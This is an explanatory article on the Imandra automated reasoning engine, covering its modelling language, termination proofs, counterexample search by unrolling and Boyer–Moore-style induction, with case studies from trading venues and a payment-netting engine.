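# The Imandra automated reasoning engine: logic, induction and region decomposition

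## What Imandra is and how to write a model it accepts

Imandra is an automated reasoning engine. The user writes a program that models a system and states a claim about the program, and Imandra searches for a mathematical proof of the claim or an input that makes it false. Imandra Inc., a company in Austin, Texas that Grant Passmore and Denis Ignatovich co-founded, develops the engine commercially. Its first market was finance, where exchanges and banks describe their trading algorithms to regulators and customers in prose, and the software does not always match the description. Passmore (2024) cites a $14 million settlement between BATS/Direct Edge and the US Securities and Exchange Commission over misrepresented trading behaviour, and Knight Capital's loss of $400 million to a system error. Imandra (2025) also lists defence and safety-critical systems among the company's markets.

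*The Imandra Automated Reasoning System (system description)* (Passmore, Cruanes et al., 2020) places the engine between three older kinds of tool. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether any values satisfy a given formula about numbers, data types and the like. It needs no guidance, but on its own it copes badly with functions that call themselves an unlimited number of times. ACL2 and other provers in the tradition of Robert Boyer and J Moore were built for such functions, and find proofs by induction largely on their own, with the user steering them by supplying lemmas. Interactive proof assistants such as Isabelle/HOL have richer, typed logics, but a person usually directs much more of the proof. Imandra uses an SMT solver, Z3, for its basic steps, adapts Boyer and Moore's induction methods, and works in a typed language where functions can take other functions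 as arguments.

### One text, two readings

That language is IML, the Imandra Modeling Language, a subset of the programming language OCaml. A program in IML that describes a system is a model of it. The simplest possible one is a single line:

```
let succ n = n + 1
```

This line is both a program that computes 6 from 5 and an equation that holds for every integer n. The user can then ask the engine to verify `fun n -> succ n > n`. This function returns true or false, and the user claims that it returns true for every n. Such a function is called a verification goal. A proof covers every value of n, whereas a test tries only some. In Imandra's *Logic and Program modes*, the engine proves this goal at once. Real goals look much the same. One in Imandra's introductory guide is that if a trading venue ranks order 1 above order 2 and order 2 above order 3, then it ranks order 1 above order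 3.

The double reading works only because IML is pure, meaning that a function's result depends only on its arguments and calling it changes nothing. If `f` could read a counter that another function updates, `f 3` might return different values at different times, and we couldn't rely on any equation about `f 3`. The engine therefore rejects even a function that prints "Hello!" as part of a model. IML is also higher-order. For example, `List.map` takes a function and a list and applies the function to every element.

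Most production code is not pure, so the modeller has to rewrite it. A Python loop that adds up payments keeps a variable `total` and overwrites it on each pass. In IML the variable becomes an argument and each pass becomes a call:

```
let rec add_up total payments =
  match payments with
  | [] -> total
  | amount :: rest -> add_up (total + amount) rest
```

`add_up 0 [5; 7]` calls `add_up 5 [7]`, which calls `add_up 12 []`, which returns 12. Models of larger systems use the same pattern. The modeller puts everything that can change into one record, the state, and writes a step function that takes a message and the current state and returns the next state. A recursive function then applies the step function to each message in a list in turn. *Imandra CodeLogician* (Lin, Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) models part of the London Stock Exchange's rulebook this way. The state holds the clock,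 the trading mode and an outstanding order, and a clock tick produces a new state whose time is one unit later.

How much the state must include depends on what the modeller wants to prove. Imandra's modelling guide, *Thinking Formally*, gives the example of a C program that sorts a list. The modeller can ignore memory allocation when proving that the output is in order, but must also model the memory manager faithfully to prove that the program never touches memory it has already freed.

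### Admission: why every function must terminate

The engine does not take a definition on trust. Before a recursive function enters the logic, the engine has to prove that it terminates on every input, and its acceptance of the definition is called admission. Imandra's *Proving Program Termination* shows what could go wrong otherwise:

```
let rec f x = f x + 1
```

This runs forever as a program, but the more serious problem is that it is contradictory as an equation. Subtracting `f x` from both sides leaves 0 = 1, and every statement, true or false, follows from a contradiction. A function that puts x in front of an endless list of x's leads to the same contradiction less obviously, because the list's length would have to equal itself plus one.

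The termination rule is stricter than consistency requires. For example, a function that sums the integers from x down to 0 and stops only when x = 0 never terminates on −1, because it continues to −2, −3 and so on. The engine rejects the definition and points to the offending call. The equation is consistent, since many mathematical functions satisfy it, differing only on negative inputs. But the engine requires a termination proof even when the equation is consistent, so the modeller has to change the test to x ≤ 0. This is a common early annoyance with code whose author knew that x would never be negative.

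To prove termination, the engine uses a termination measure, a quantity computed from the arguments that gets strictly smaller at every recursive call. For the corrected sum, the measure is x, with negative values counted as 0. Since the measure is a natural number, it cannot decrease forever, so the recursion must end. The engine usually finds a measure automatically for functions that recurse through a list or a tree, but the two examples in the 2020 paper need a hint.

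**Ackermann's function** is a standard test because its values grow so fast:

- A(m, n) = n + 1 when m ≤ 0
- A(m, n) = A(m − 1, 1) when m > 0 and n ≤ 0
- A(m, n) = A(m − 1, A(m, n − 1)) otherwise

By default, the engine tries m as the measure and fails, because the inner call A(m, n − 1) leaves m unchanged. Using n fails too, because the outer call replaces n with the result of the inner call, which can be far larger. The number of steps left to run is, in principle, a valid natural-number measure, but it grows about as fast as Ackermann's function itself, so it doesn't help define the function.

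Ordinals solve this. They continue the counting numbers past infinity, so after 0, 1, 2 and so on come ω, ω + 1, ω + 2, and eventually 2·ω and 3·ω. (Textbooks usually write ω·2 where Imandra prints 2·ω.) Every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, however high it starts. Passmore and colleagues assign the ordinal m·ω + n to A(m, n), and the engine must then check three calls.

| Recursive call | Condition | Measure before | Measure after |
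|---|---|---|---|
| A(m − 1, 1) | m > 0, n ≤ 0 | m·ω | (m − 1)·ω + 1 |
| A(m, n − 1) | m > 0, n > 0 | m·ω + n | m·ω + (n − 1) |
| A(m − 1, k), where k = A(m, n − 1) | m > 0, n > 0 | m·ω + n | (m − 1)·ω + k |

In the last row, the measure falls however large k is, because losing one ω outweighs any finite gain. For example, A(2, 1) leads to A(1, 3), which raises the second argument from 1 to 3 but lowers the measure from 2·ω + 1 to ω + 3. The user specifies this ordering with the annotation `[@@adm m,n]`, which makes Imandra compare m first, and n only where m is equal.

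**Left-pad** fails for a different reason. `left_pad c n xs` puts copies of the character c in front of the list xs until the list has length n. Neither c nor n changes, and xs grows, so no argument gets smaller and no ordering of the arguments helps. However, the gap between n and the length of xs does shrink. The function calls itself only while the list is shorter than n, so the gap is at least 1 before each call and one less after it. With n = 5 and a list of three elements, the gap is 2, and two calls later it is 0. The only difficulty is finding this measure, which is an ordinary integer. The user supplies its formula with a `[@@measure ...]` annotation.

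In the logic, ordinals are data that a user can print, add and compare. The logic includes an axiom that every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. The available ordinals are those below ε0, the smallest ordinal greater than every tower ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Induction up to ε0 means that a claim holds for every ordinal below ε0 if, at each of them, it follows from the claim at all smaller ones. This principle is strong enough that Gerhard Gentzen used it in 1936 to prove that the usual axioms of arithmetic are free of contradiction, which cannot be proved from those axioms alone. Proving that some functions terminate requires larger ordinals, but these functions come mostly from mathematical logic and seldom from business software. The engine also uses termination proofs later to build induction schemes.

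### From higher-order programs to first-order formulas

An SMT solver cannot work directly with a function like `List.map` that takes any function and any type of list. The engine therefore rewrites each goal, along with every definition the goal depends on, into first-order form, where functions take only data and every type is concrete. Passmore and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that adding 1 to every element of a list keeps its length:

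```
List.length (List.map (fun x -> x + 1) l) = List.length l
```

The rewriting makes three changes. It gives the nameless function `fun x -> x + 1` a name, it replaces the general list type with a type of integer lists, and it makes a private copy of `List.map` with the named function already built in. Up to the choice of names, the copy looks like this:

```
let bump x = x + 1
let rec map_bump = function
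  | Nil -> Nil
  | Cons (x, rest) -> Cons (bump x, map_bump rest)
```

The goal becomes `length_int (map_bump l) = length_int l`, where no function takes another function as an argument any more. The theorem still needs induction, but the solver can now handle its terms.

This rewriting also limits the language because, according to the 2020 paper, every admitted definition must have such a translation. A function that called itself at ever larger types (lists, then lists of lists, and so on) would not qualify, because it would need infinitely many copies. Types must also be well-founded, so a type is not allowed if every value of it must contain another value of the same type. Goals range over all inputs by default, so to claim that for every x some suitable y exists, the user must supply a function that computes y from x.

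Imandra's types are also simpler than those of some proof assistants. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) set up the same problem in four provers. A car steered by a neural network has to stay on the road in a shifting crosswind. Agda and Rocq have dependent types, which can contain values, so the type of an array of numbers can state its dimensions. Imandra and Isabelle/HOL lack them. In Imandra, an array became a record with one list for the dimensions and another for the contents. The type doesn't ensure that the two lists agree, so the team wrote validity checks, in a library of 1,739 lines. In exchange, every proposition in Imandra is a true-or-false function that a user can run.

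The team proved the car safe in all four provers. For a second case, a device that doses an antibiotic, it used only Rocq, because the proof needed derivatives and exponentials. Imandra's standard libraries have neither. Imandra does support real numbers better than Agda, where the team had to use fractions instead.

### Imandra Core and ImandraX

Much of the older documentation, including the termination notebook above, describes Imandra Core. The current version, ImandraX, dates from February 2025 and keeps the same logic. Of the many differences between the two, a few matter to anyone following an old example. Core's main interface was an interactive prompt, where users could mix models with arbitrary OCaml code and pass values between them. ImandraX drops that link to the OCaml runtime. Users work through an editor plugin or a command-line checker, and Python or OCaml programs can call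 the engine over HTTP. Opaque functions, which the next part explains, now need an explicit type. Proof hints have a new syntax under a single annotation, `[@@by ...]`, so old hints need rewriting.

Core proved statements in order and stopped at the first failure. ImandraX works on all of them at once, assuming for each that the earlier lemmas hold. This saves a lot of waiting, but a lemma may show as proved even though one it relies on has failed, so its proof counts only once the earlier lemmas have been proved. ImandraX may also assume that a non-terminating function terminates, try to prove a lemma about it, and run until it times out.

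### Whether the model matches the code

Everything the engine proves is about the IML text. Whether it also holds for the production software depends on how closely the two match, and they most commonly differ in how they handle numbers. Integers in IML have no maximum size, as Imandra's notes on extracting OCaml code explain, while OCaml's own integers do. The goal `succ n > n` is therefore a theorem in IML but false for the largest native OCaml integer, because adding 1 to it wraps round to the most negative. Similarly, the type `real` stands for exact real numbers, so a model that uses it for Python's floating-point numbers has no rounding errors for the engine to find. A modeller can describe machine arithmetic explicitly, but this takes considerable work. Imandra reports a formal model of the IEEE P3109 floating-point formats, which are under 16 bits wide.

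For a library call that the modeller cannot or will not describe, IML has opaque functions, which have a type but no definition. Imandra's modelling guide treats Python's `random()` as opaque, inside a function that returns 1 if the random number is above 0.4, 2 if it is between 0 and 0.4, and 3 if it is negative. Even with no information about `random`, the engine can prove that the result is 1, 2 or 3. To prove more, the user adds an axiom, a statement that the engine accepts without proof. With an axiom that the number lies between 0 and 1, the engine can rule out 3. As an illustration, the guide then adds a second axiom, that the number is at most 0.3, and the engine proves that the function always returns 2. This second axiom is false for Python's `random()`, which goes up to 1, so the real program returns 1 more often than not.

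Imandra's admission checks keep contradictory definitions out of the logic, but they don't cover axioms, so a contradictory axiom can make the logic inconsistent. For example, declaring an opaque function `f` and adding the axiom `f x = f x + 1` makes 0 = 1 provable. A less obvious problem is that an opaque function always returns the same output for the same input. If `random` takes no real input, Imandra can prove that any two random draws are equal.

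Daggitt and colleagues make better use of the same mechanism. They represent their neural network in Imandra as an opaque function, with an axiom that bounds how far its steering may deviate from a simple formula. The bound is an assumption in Imandra, but a separate tool built for neural networks has already checked it.

If a model has to run, an approximation can replace the opaque function. For sine, the guide uses a six-term polynomial, which is accurate to about nine decimal places at x = 1 but gives roughly −1,057 at x = 10 instead of about −0.54. Any proof that relies on it therefore needs a stated range for x.

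Language models increasingly do the translation. CodeLogician, the company's tool for this, has a language model read Python source, turn loops into recursion, mark unknown library calls as opaque, and revise the IML until the engine admits it. Lin and colleagues describe the result as functionally equivalent to the source at the chosen level of abstraction, but admission shows only that the definitions are well-typed and terminate, which can also be true of a mistranslation. As a check, they offer a full list of the model's distinct behaviours, which a person can read through, and tests generated from it. The verification goals can also be wrong. In Imandra's *Using Claude & CodeLogician to formally verify a Stripe Payment Flow*, the company reports that the language model Claude wrote logically flawed goals "with full confidence", confusing the intended meaning with the formal statement.

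The netting engine in the CodeLogician paper shows how much such details matter. Netting replaces many payments among a group with one net balance per member. The Python code goes through the trades, subtracts each amount from the payer's balance and adds it to the receiver's. Lin and colleagues want to show that the balances sum to zero and that netting never increases exposure. They report finding two bugs and, after repairs, proving both properties.

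The first bug is that the code accepted negative amounts. The counterexample is a trade of −10,834 in which payer and receiver are both the empty string, and the paper reports an exposure of 21,668 after netting, against 10,834 before. The printed code gives 0 instead, because it adds the amount to and subtracts it from the same balance. (The full listing in the appendix would reject the trade, since it already disallows both negative amounts and trades with oneself.) With two different names the code would give 21,668, but the negative amount would not be the cause. An ordinary payment of 100 from A to B leaves balances of −100 and +100, which add up to an exposure of 200 against a gross amount of 100. So the property, as written in the Python code, fails on the simplest valid trade, and the engine must have proved a different formula after the repair. A formula that compares each member's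 balance with that member's own trades would be true, but the case study does not print the IML goal.

The second bug, floating-point rounding, is real. If A pays 0.1 to B and 0.2 to C, the three balances in standard double-precision arithmetic sum to about −2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ instead of zero. The paper credits the discovery to "CodeLogician", a name that covers both the language model and the engine, and gives no counterexample. The engine is unlikely to have found the bug. If the translation turned Python's floats into IML's exact reals, which is the direct way to do it, then every trade subtracts and adds the same amount, and the zero-sum property is true. To refute it, the engine would have needed an explicit model of floating-point arithmetic, and the paper mentions none. More probably, the language model recognised a well-known weakness of floats in financial code. That is useful, but a careful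 reviewer would notice it too, and it doesn't guarantee that other rounding faults would be found. The repair switched the code to Python's `Decimal` type, which by default rounds to 28 significant digits. That is ample for cash but still not exact, as arithmetic on an IML `real` is.

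## Searching for counterexamples by unrolling recursive functions

Once the engine has admitted a model, the user's first few goals about it are usually false, because the model has a mistake or the goal lacks a condition that its author assumed. Passmore and colleagues therefore first try unrolling on almost every goal. Unrolling searches for counterexamples by replacing recursive calls with their definitions one at a time. They try induction only when this search stops finding counterexamples. A failed induction leaves a formula that the engine could not prove, and it may take a while to work out whether the goal is false or the proof needs another lemma, whereas a counterexample is an input that the user can run. Unrolling also needs no preparation because, according to Imandra's *Unrolling*, it generally ignores the lemmas that the user has proved so far.

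### How the search works

The engine negates the goal and passes the resulting formula to the SMT solver in the first-order form described earlier. Any solution of this formula is a counterexample to the goal. At first the solver has no definition for a recursive call such as `fact(x)`, and treats `fact` as an unknown function that gives equal outputs for equal inputs. If the engine did nothing more, the solver could satisfy `fact(x) = 7` by assigning 7 to `fact(x)`, although no factorial equals 7.

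To prevent this, the engine creates a reachability literal for each call, a new true-or-false variable that must be true whenever evaluation reaches the call. As long as it has not expanded a call, it tells the solver to assume that the call's literal is false. This rules out every input whose evaluation would need the call. The engine then repeats three steps:

1. The solver looks for a solution under these assumptions. If it finds one, the search ends with a counterexample, and evaluating that counterexample uses only calls that the engine has already expanded.
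2. If there is no solution, the solver returns an unsat core, a set of assumptions that was enough to cause the contradiction. If the core is empty, the contradiction does not depend on the unexpanded calls at all. No input can then satisfy the negated goal, so the search ends with a proof for every input.
3. Otherwise, the engine picks a call from the core and expands it. It makes the call's literal true and adds an equation between the call and the function's body. For each new call in the body, it adds a rule that the new call's literal must be true if evaluation takes the branch that contains it.

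The search also ends when it reaches a limit on the number of steps, which is 100 by default in ImandraX.

The choice in step 3 must be fair, meaning that the engine must eventually pick every call. Suppose the user asks for a number x and a list l such that either fact(x) = 0 or l has two elements. No factorial is 0, but the solver cannot rule this out, because it allows the next unexpanded factorial call to return 0. If the engine always picked the factorial call, it would expand factorials forever and never reach the two-element list.

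Philippe Suter, Ali Sinan Köksal and Viktor Kuncak published a similar procedure in *Satisfiability Modulo Recursive Programs* in 2011. Their procedure uses a literal for each occurrence of a call, while Imandra uses one for each distinct call. For example, fib(n) calls fib(n − 1) and fib(n − 2), and fib(n − 1) calls fib(n − 2) again. Imandra uses the same literal for both occurrences of fib(n − 2), so a single expansion unblocks both.

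### Finding x with factorial(x) = 6

Passmore and colleagues define factorial as `fact(x) = if x > 1 then x * fact(x-1) else 1`. The body contains one call, fact(x − 1), and evaluation reaches it only when x > 1. To find an x whose factorial is 6, the engine needs four checks:

| Calls expanded so far | Inputs the solver may use | Possible values of fact(x) | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
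| none | none | none | core contains fact(x) |
| fact(x) | x ≤ 1 | 1 | core contains fact(x − 1) |
| fact(x), fact(x − 1) | x ≤ 2 | 1, 2 | core contains fact(x − 2) |
| fact(x), fact(x − 1), fact(x − 2) | x ≤ 3 | 1, 2, 6 | solution: x = 3 |

The first check always fails because the formula contains fact(x), so every input needs that call. Each expansion then allows one more value of x. The solver never assigns a guessed value to an unexpanded call, so when it returns x = 3, the factorial of 3 really is 6.

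The same process can also end in a proof. Imandra's example is a function that counts down:

```
let rec f x = if x <= 0 then 1 else f (x - 1)
```

The goal is to prove that f x = 1 for every x below 99. ImandraX expands 99 calls, from f(x) to f(x − 98). Evaluation could reach the next call only if x were at least 99, which the goal excludes. Every remaining branch returns 1, the core is empty, and ImandraX prints "Proved". For x below 100, the proof needs one more expansion, which exceeds the default limit, so ImandraX reports the result as unknown.

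### A true goal that unrolling cannot settle

An example goal is that a list's length is never negative. The length of an empty list is 0, and the length of any other list is 1 plus the length of its tail, the list without its first element. To refute the goal, the engine looks for a list l with length(l) < 0. After it expands length(l), the solver may use only the empty list, whose length is 0, so it finds no counterexample. The core contains the assumption that blocks the call length(tail of l), because without it the solver could set the tail's length to −2 and get −1 for the whole list. Expanding this call leads to the same problem with the next tail. After k expansions, the engine has ruled out every list with fewer than k elements, and the core still contains the assumption that blocks the last unexpanded call.

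*Reasoning about Algebraic Data Types with Abstractions* (2016) describes the same failure for a function that computes the size of a tree. Its remedy is to give the solver a constraint on the possible values of an unexpanded call, after checking that the constraint holds for the smallest trees and carries over from subtrees to the trees that contain them. With the constraint that lengths are at least 0, the list goal becomes easy, since 1 plus a non-negative number cannot be negative. In an earlier report, *On Satisfiability Modulo Computable Functions*, Suter, Köksal and Kuncak similarly list functions "annotated with inductive postconditions" among the cases where their procedure always terminates. In both cases somebody has to supply the constraint, and checking it requires a small proof by induction.

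According to Imandra's documentation, unrolling can always prove "a wide class of theorems" about functions that combine the elements of a structure one by one. Length is such a function, so the class evidently leaves out some very simple theorems.

When the search reaches its limit, the user learns only that there is no counterexample up to k steps. If the user set the limit explicitly, ImandraX prints "Proved up to (N_steps 100)" instead of reporting the result as unknown, but the evidence is the same. Each step is a single expansion, so if a goal has several recursive functions, they share the 100 steps. The older Imandra Core edition of Imandra's *Unrolling* describes an alternative that is easier to interpret, in which the user could limit the depth of the data. The engine added this limit to the goal as a condition, so a successful proof covered all data up to that depth. ImandraX does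 not support this yet.

### What "complete for counterexamples" promises

Imandra's developers call unrolling "complete for counterexamples" on a wide class of problems, meaning that if a counterexample exists, the search will in principle find one. Every function in the model terminates, so evaluating the goal on the counterexample takes finitely many calls. Fair selection eventually expands all of these calls, unless the search finds another counterexample first. Once they are expanded, no assumption excludes the counterexample, so the solver can find it.

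This argument holds only if the solver can always decide the formulas it is given. Such solvers exist for data types and for linear arithmetic, where formulas never multiply two unknowns together, but no algorithm can decide every formula about whole numbers with unrestricted multiplication. Factorial multiplies x by an unknown result, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover it, but the search for 6 still works because only a few values of x matter.

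The search must also run long enough. The goal `List.length l <> 200` is false, but the engine has to expand 201 calls to reach a list of 200 elements, and by default it stops at 100. The user can raise the limit, though later checks involve larger formulas. The current `unroll` command, documented in Imandra's *Tactics*, also has a time limit for each solver query, and a search that reaches it may miss a counterexample.

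There is no such general guarantee for true goals, as the list example shows. Unrolling is guaranteed to give an answer for both true and false goals only in restricted classes. One such class is goals that have no recursive functions and use only data types and linear arithmetic.

### Counterexamples that run

A counterexample from Imandra is a value in the same language as the model, so the user can run the model on it and watch the goal fail. This also works when part of the counterexample is a function. In one demonstration, Passmore and colleagues ask for a function f and a list of five integers that satisfy a condition. Starting from 0, the program repeatedly applies f to the running value and adds the next element of the list, and the final value must be 100. The engine returns the list [571; 8855; 7149; 8098; −6183] and invents this function:

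| Input to f | Output of f | Next element | New running value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 | 571 | 609 |
| 609 | 2437 | 8855 | 11292 |
| 11292 | 1796 | 7149 | 8945 |
| 8945 | 5853 | 8098 | 13951 |
| 13951 | 6283 | −6183 | 100 |

For every input not in the table, f also returns 38. A short table is enough because a terminating run applies f only finitely many times. The engine is equally free to choose what opaque functions return, so counterexamples that involve them need caution. If Python's `random()` is opaque in the model and no axiom restricts it, the engine may produce a counterexample where `random()` returns −5, which is correct for the model but cannot happen in the real program.

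Imandra Core placed each counterexample in a module called CX inside the user's OCaml session, where any OCaml code could use it. ImandraX no longer has that link to the OCaml session, so its editor plugin lets the user copy the counterexample as source text and run it with the `eval` command. Programs that call the engine over HTTP receive both the source text and an encoded version that Python or OCaml can decode. An `extract` command generates OCaml code to convert values in each direction, which restores most of the old behaviour with some extra setup.

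### An order that expires too early

Lin and colleagues found a counterexample in their model of the London Stock Exchange's rulebook, which they had extended for the purpose. The model covers an auction, in which the venue collects orders for a while and then matches them all at once in a step called the uncross. A good-till-time order expires at a time the client sets. If that time falls during the collecting phase, the exchange's rules require the order to stay until after the uncross so that it can take part. The model implements this by postponing the expiry to one tick after the scheduled uncross. Under a second rule in the model, the venue delays the uncross by an extension period if some market orders, which accept any price, would remain unmatched.

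The goal was to prove that an uncross and an order's expiry never happen on the same tick. The engine needed only two clock ticks to refute this, because it chooses the starting state as well as the messages. In the starting state, the time is 2699 and both events are due at 2700. Market orders remain, and the extension period is 1.

On the first tick, the time becomes 2700. The model has postponed the expiry to 2701, so the order stays. The uncross is due, but the market orders delay it to 2701 as well. On the second tick, the time becomes 2701 and both events happen. The model checks for expiry first within a tick, so it removes the order before the uncross, and the order misses the auction that the rule was supposed to keep it in.

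Each rule works correctly alone, and the fault appears only when they interact. The goal covers only some cases of this fault. With an extension period of 2, the order still expires at 2701, but the uncross moves to 2702. This run satisfies the goal because the two events no longer coincide, yet the order misses the auction by one tick. A developer who fixed only the case in the counterexample could prove the goal and still break the exchange's rule. A better goal would state that no order expires during an auction before the uncross.

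### A ranking that goes in a circle

The second case is a dark pool, a private trading venue that doesn't display its orders, run by the bank UBS. In *Case Study*, Ignatovich and Passmore (2015) modelled it in about 800 lines of IML, using the description UBS filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission in June 2015. The commission had fined UBS earlier that year over other features of the venue.

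The goal was transitivity, the ranking property from the introductory guide, which sorting depends on. Imandra later published the ranking part of the model as a worked example. The ranking function is not recursive, so the engine had nothing to unroll. The solver refuted the goal in a single check, which took 0.042 seconds. Running the model on the counterexample confirmed that order 1 ranks above order 2 and order 2 ranks above order 3, but order 1 does not rank above order 3.

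That first counterexample had a best offer of −2437, which no market would quote. The modellers added conditions that prices be positive and that the best offer exceed the best bid, among others, and ran the search again. It returned three buy orders, all with an effective price of 8858:

| Order | Type | Time received | Quantity left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | firm (market order) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | conditional | 2 | 1 |
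| 3 | conditional | 0 | 0 |

A conditional order is an expression of interest that the client must confirm before it trades. In the model, a firm order and a conditional order at the same price rank by time, so order 1 ranks above order 2. Two conditional orders at the same price rank by quantity, so order 2 ranks above order 3. But order 3 ranks above order 1 because it arrived earlier, so the ranking is circular. The example is still unrealistic because order 3 has nothing left to trade, but the ranking would also be circular if orders 2 and 3 had quantities of 2 and 1.

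Ignatovich and Passmore had no knowledge of the venue's software and did not consult UBS, and they note that the filing is ambiguous. The filing ranks firm orders by price and time, ranks conditional orders by price, quantity and time, and puts firm orders first when price and time are equal. It has no explicit rule for a firm and a conditional order that arrive at different times, so the modellers assumed that the earlier one wins. If firm orders always came before conditional ones at the same price, the circle would disappear. The counterexample therefore shows a gap in the published description but does not establish how the venue ranked its orders.

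## Proving a property for all inputs by induction

Unrolling could not prove that a list's length is never negative, because there was always a longer list left to check. Induction proves it in two steps. The first shows that the empty list has length 0. The second assumes that the tail of a list has a length of at least 0 and shows that the whole list does too, because it is one element longer. This assumption about the tail is called the induction hypothesis.

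A goal about several functions and variables can usually be split into cases in many ways, and the wrong split does not lead to a proof. An induction scheme lists the cases that a particular proof must cover. When the user adds `[@@by auto]` to a goal, Imandra chooses the scheme.

### Where an induction scheme comes from

By default the scheme copies the way a function in the goal calls itself. One example in Imandra's *Induction* is a function that builds a list of n copies of c:

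```
let rec repeat c n =
  if n > 0 then c :: repeat c (n-1) else []
```

To prove that `repeat c n` has length n whenever n ≥ 0, the engine considers two cases. When n ≤ 0, the function returns an empty list without calling itself, so the engine must prove the claim directly. The claim covers only n = 0 here, and the empty list has length 0. When n > 0, the function calls itself on n − 1, so the engine may assume that `repeat c (n-1)` has length n − 1. The length of `repeat c n` is one more than that, which is 1 + (n − 1) = n.

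The termination measure makes this reasoning sound. Suppose the engine proved both cases but the claim still failed for some inputs. Take one of those inputs with the smallest measure. The function must call itself on this input, since the engine proved the claim for inputs where it doesn't. The call has a smaller measure, so the claim holds there, and by the second case it also holds for the original input, which is a contradiction. Without a measure, a function that called itself forever on the same argument would give the scheme "the claim holds for x if it holds for x", and the engine could prove any false statement.

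Ackermann's function shows why a tailored induction scheme is useful. In the proof that A(m, n) > n for all integers m and n, the hard case is where A(m, n) is defined as A(m − 1, k), with k = A(m, n − 1). The scheme provides one hypothesis for each of these two recursive calls. The hypothesis for the inner call gives k > n − 1, so k is at least n. The hypothesis for the outer call gives A(m − 1, k) > k, so A(m, n) > n. Ordinary induction on m alone or n alone would provide only one of these hypotheses.

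If a goal contains several recursive functions, Imandra merges and scores the candidate induction schemes. For x @ (y @ z) = (x @ y) @ z, where @ joins two lists, both x and y are candidates for induction. Because @ recurses on its first argument, induction on x lets Imandra expand every call the proof needs to expand. Under induction on y, x @ y cannot be expanded because whether x is empty is unknown.

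The user can override the engine's choice of induction scheme. Structural induction takes its cases from a type definition instead of a function. For a binary tree, the engine proves the claim for a leaf and then for a node, assuming it for both subtrees. This is useful when no function in the goal recurses over the variable, but it works only for data types such as lists and trees, not for `int`. A user can also write a function only for its pattern of recursion, and the engine ignores what it returns. A claim that carries over from n − 2 to n, but not from n − 1, might need this. According to Imandra, such hand-written schemes are rare, since naming a function already in the goal is usually enough.

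### The six steps of the waterfall

The `auto` command runs the waterfall, which Imandra's developers adapted from Boyer and Moore. According to Imandra's *Waterfall*, the engine keeps a pool of clauses, each a set of hypotheses with a conclusion. It takes out one clause and tries six steps on it in order. If a step changes the clause, the result goes back into the pool and starts again from the first step. The engine removes clauses it has proved, and the goal is proved when the pool is empty.

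1. Simplification applies earlier lemmas, opens function definitions, settles questions about arithmetic and data types, and splits the clause into cases. It comes first because it finishes off more clauses than any other step.
2. The unrolling check runs a short search for a counterexample. It never changes the clause, though now and then it proves it. There is no point in preparing a false clause for induction.
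3. Destructor elimination removes expressions that take data apart. If a clause mentions the head and tail of x, the engine writes x as a :: b, so the head becomes a and the tail becomes b. Schemes state their hypotheses in terms of tails, and a later induction needs a plain variable to work on.
4. Fertilization uses an equation among the hypotheses to replace one side by the other in the conclusion, and then throws the equation away. During an induction, the engine prefers to substitute into only one side of the conclusion. Imandra calls this cross-fertilization.
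5. Generalization replaces an expression that occurs in several places with a new variable. The engine does this only when an induction is already under way.
6. Induction finds a scheme and applies it. It comes last because it creates new clauses, all of which have to go through the waterfall themselves.

The steps are also ordered from safe to risky. The first three preserve the truth of the clause. Fertilization can turn a true clause into a false one by discarding a hypothesis that the proof still needs, and generalization can do so by making the clause too general.

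### Reversing a list twice

The standard demonstration is that reversing a list twice gives the original list back:

```
let rec rev = function
  | [] -> []
  | a :: b -> rev b @ [a]
```

Simplification and the unrolling check do not settle `rev (rev x) = x`, and the goal offers nothing to eliminate or substitute, so it reaches step 6. The scheme comes from `rev`. The empty list is immediate. For a non-empty x, the clause then changes as follows:

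| Step | Hypothesis | Still to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Induction on x | rev (rev (tl x)) = tl x | rev (rev x) = x |
| Simplification | rev (rev (tl x)) = tl x | rev (rev (tl x) @ [hd x]) = x |
| Destructor elimination | rev (rev b) = b | rev (rev b @ [a]) = a :: b |
| Fertilization | none | rev (rev b @ [a]) = a :: rev (rev b) |
| Generalization | none | rev (g @ [a]) = a :: rev g |

The fertilization step replaces b on the right with rev (rev b). This makes the right side longer, but rev b now occurs on both sides, so the engine can replace it with a new variable g. If the engine had also substituted on the left, the two sides would no longer have matched.

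Without generalization, each further induction on b would put another element after rev b. The general statement is about any list g, and it makes sense on its own because the last element a of a list comes first in the reversal.

The second induction is on g. If g is empty, both sides equal [a]. Otherwise g is c :: d, and the induction hypothesis is rev (d @ [a]) = a :: rev d. The left side, rev (c :: (d @ [a])), expands to rev (d @ [a]) @ [c]. By the hypothesis this equals (a :: rev d) @ [c], which is a :: (rev d @ [c]). The right side, a :: rev (c :: d), also expands to a :: (rev d @ [c]).

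Passmore and colleagues print part of Imandra's own run, and it fits this account. The engine names the new variable `gen_1`. The visible subgoal assumes that `gen_1` is not empty and that the equation holds for its tail, so it is the second step case before destructor elimination. The output also lists induction schemes from both `rev` and `List.append`. Only the end differs, because the engine closes the subgoal with the unrolling check instead of simplification. In the same session, unrolling alone had proved the original goal only up to 25 steps. Unrolling can finish inside the induction because the induction hypothesis already relates the calls it would otherwise have to keep expanding.

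### When the proof gets stuck

Generalization sometimes turns a true clause into a false one. For example, if a clause is true only because squares are never negative, and the engine replaces `square x` with a variable v, the new clause is false for v = −1. Imandra therefore runs the unrolling check on each proposed generalization and drops those for which it finds a counterexample. The check can miss a false generalization if it can't reach a counterexample. This wastes time but doesn't affect soundness, because the engine then fails to prove the general clause.

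If a clause passes through all six steps unchanged, the engine stops and prints checkpoints, the formulas where it got stuck, with suggested lemmas. If it had missed the generalization above, the user would see rev (rev b @ [a]) and could prove rev (g @ [a]) = a :: rev g as a separate lemma. With this lemma, the double reversal needs only one induction, because simplification turns the left side into a :: rev (rev b), which the induction hypothesis reduces to a :: b.

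A lemma helps automatically only if the user installs it as a rule, and there are four classes:

| Class | Example | What the engine does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite, `[@@rw]` | length (rev x) = length x | replaces the left side with the right |
| Forward-chaining, `[@@fc]` | length x ≥ 0 | adds the fact to the background whenever length x occurs |
| Elimination, `[@@elim]` | if y ≥ x, then x + (y − x) = y | replaces y − x with a variable d, and y with x + d |
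| Generalization, `[@@gen]` | square n ≥ 0 | attaches the fact to the variable that replaces square n |

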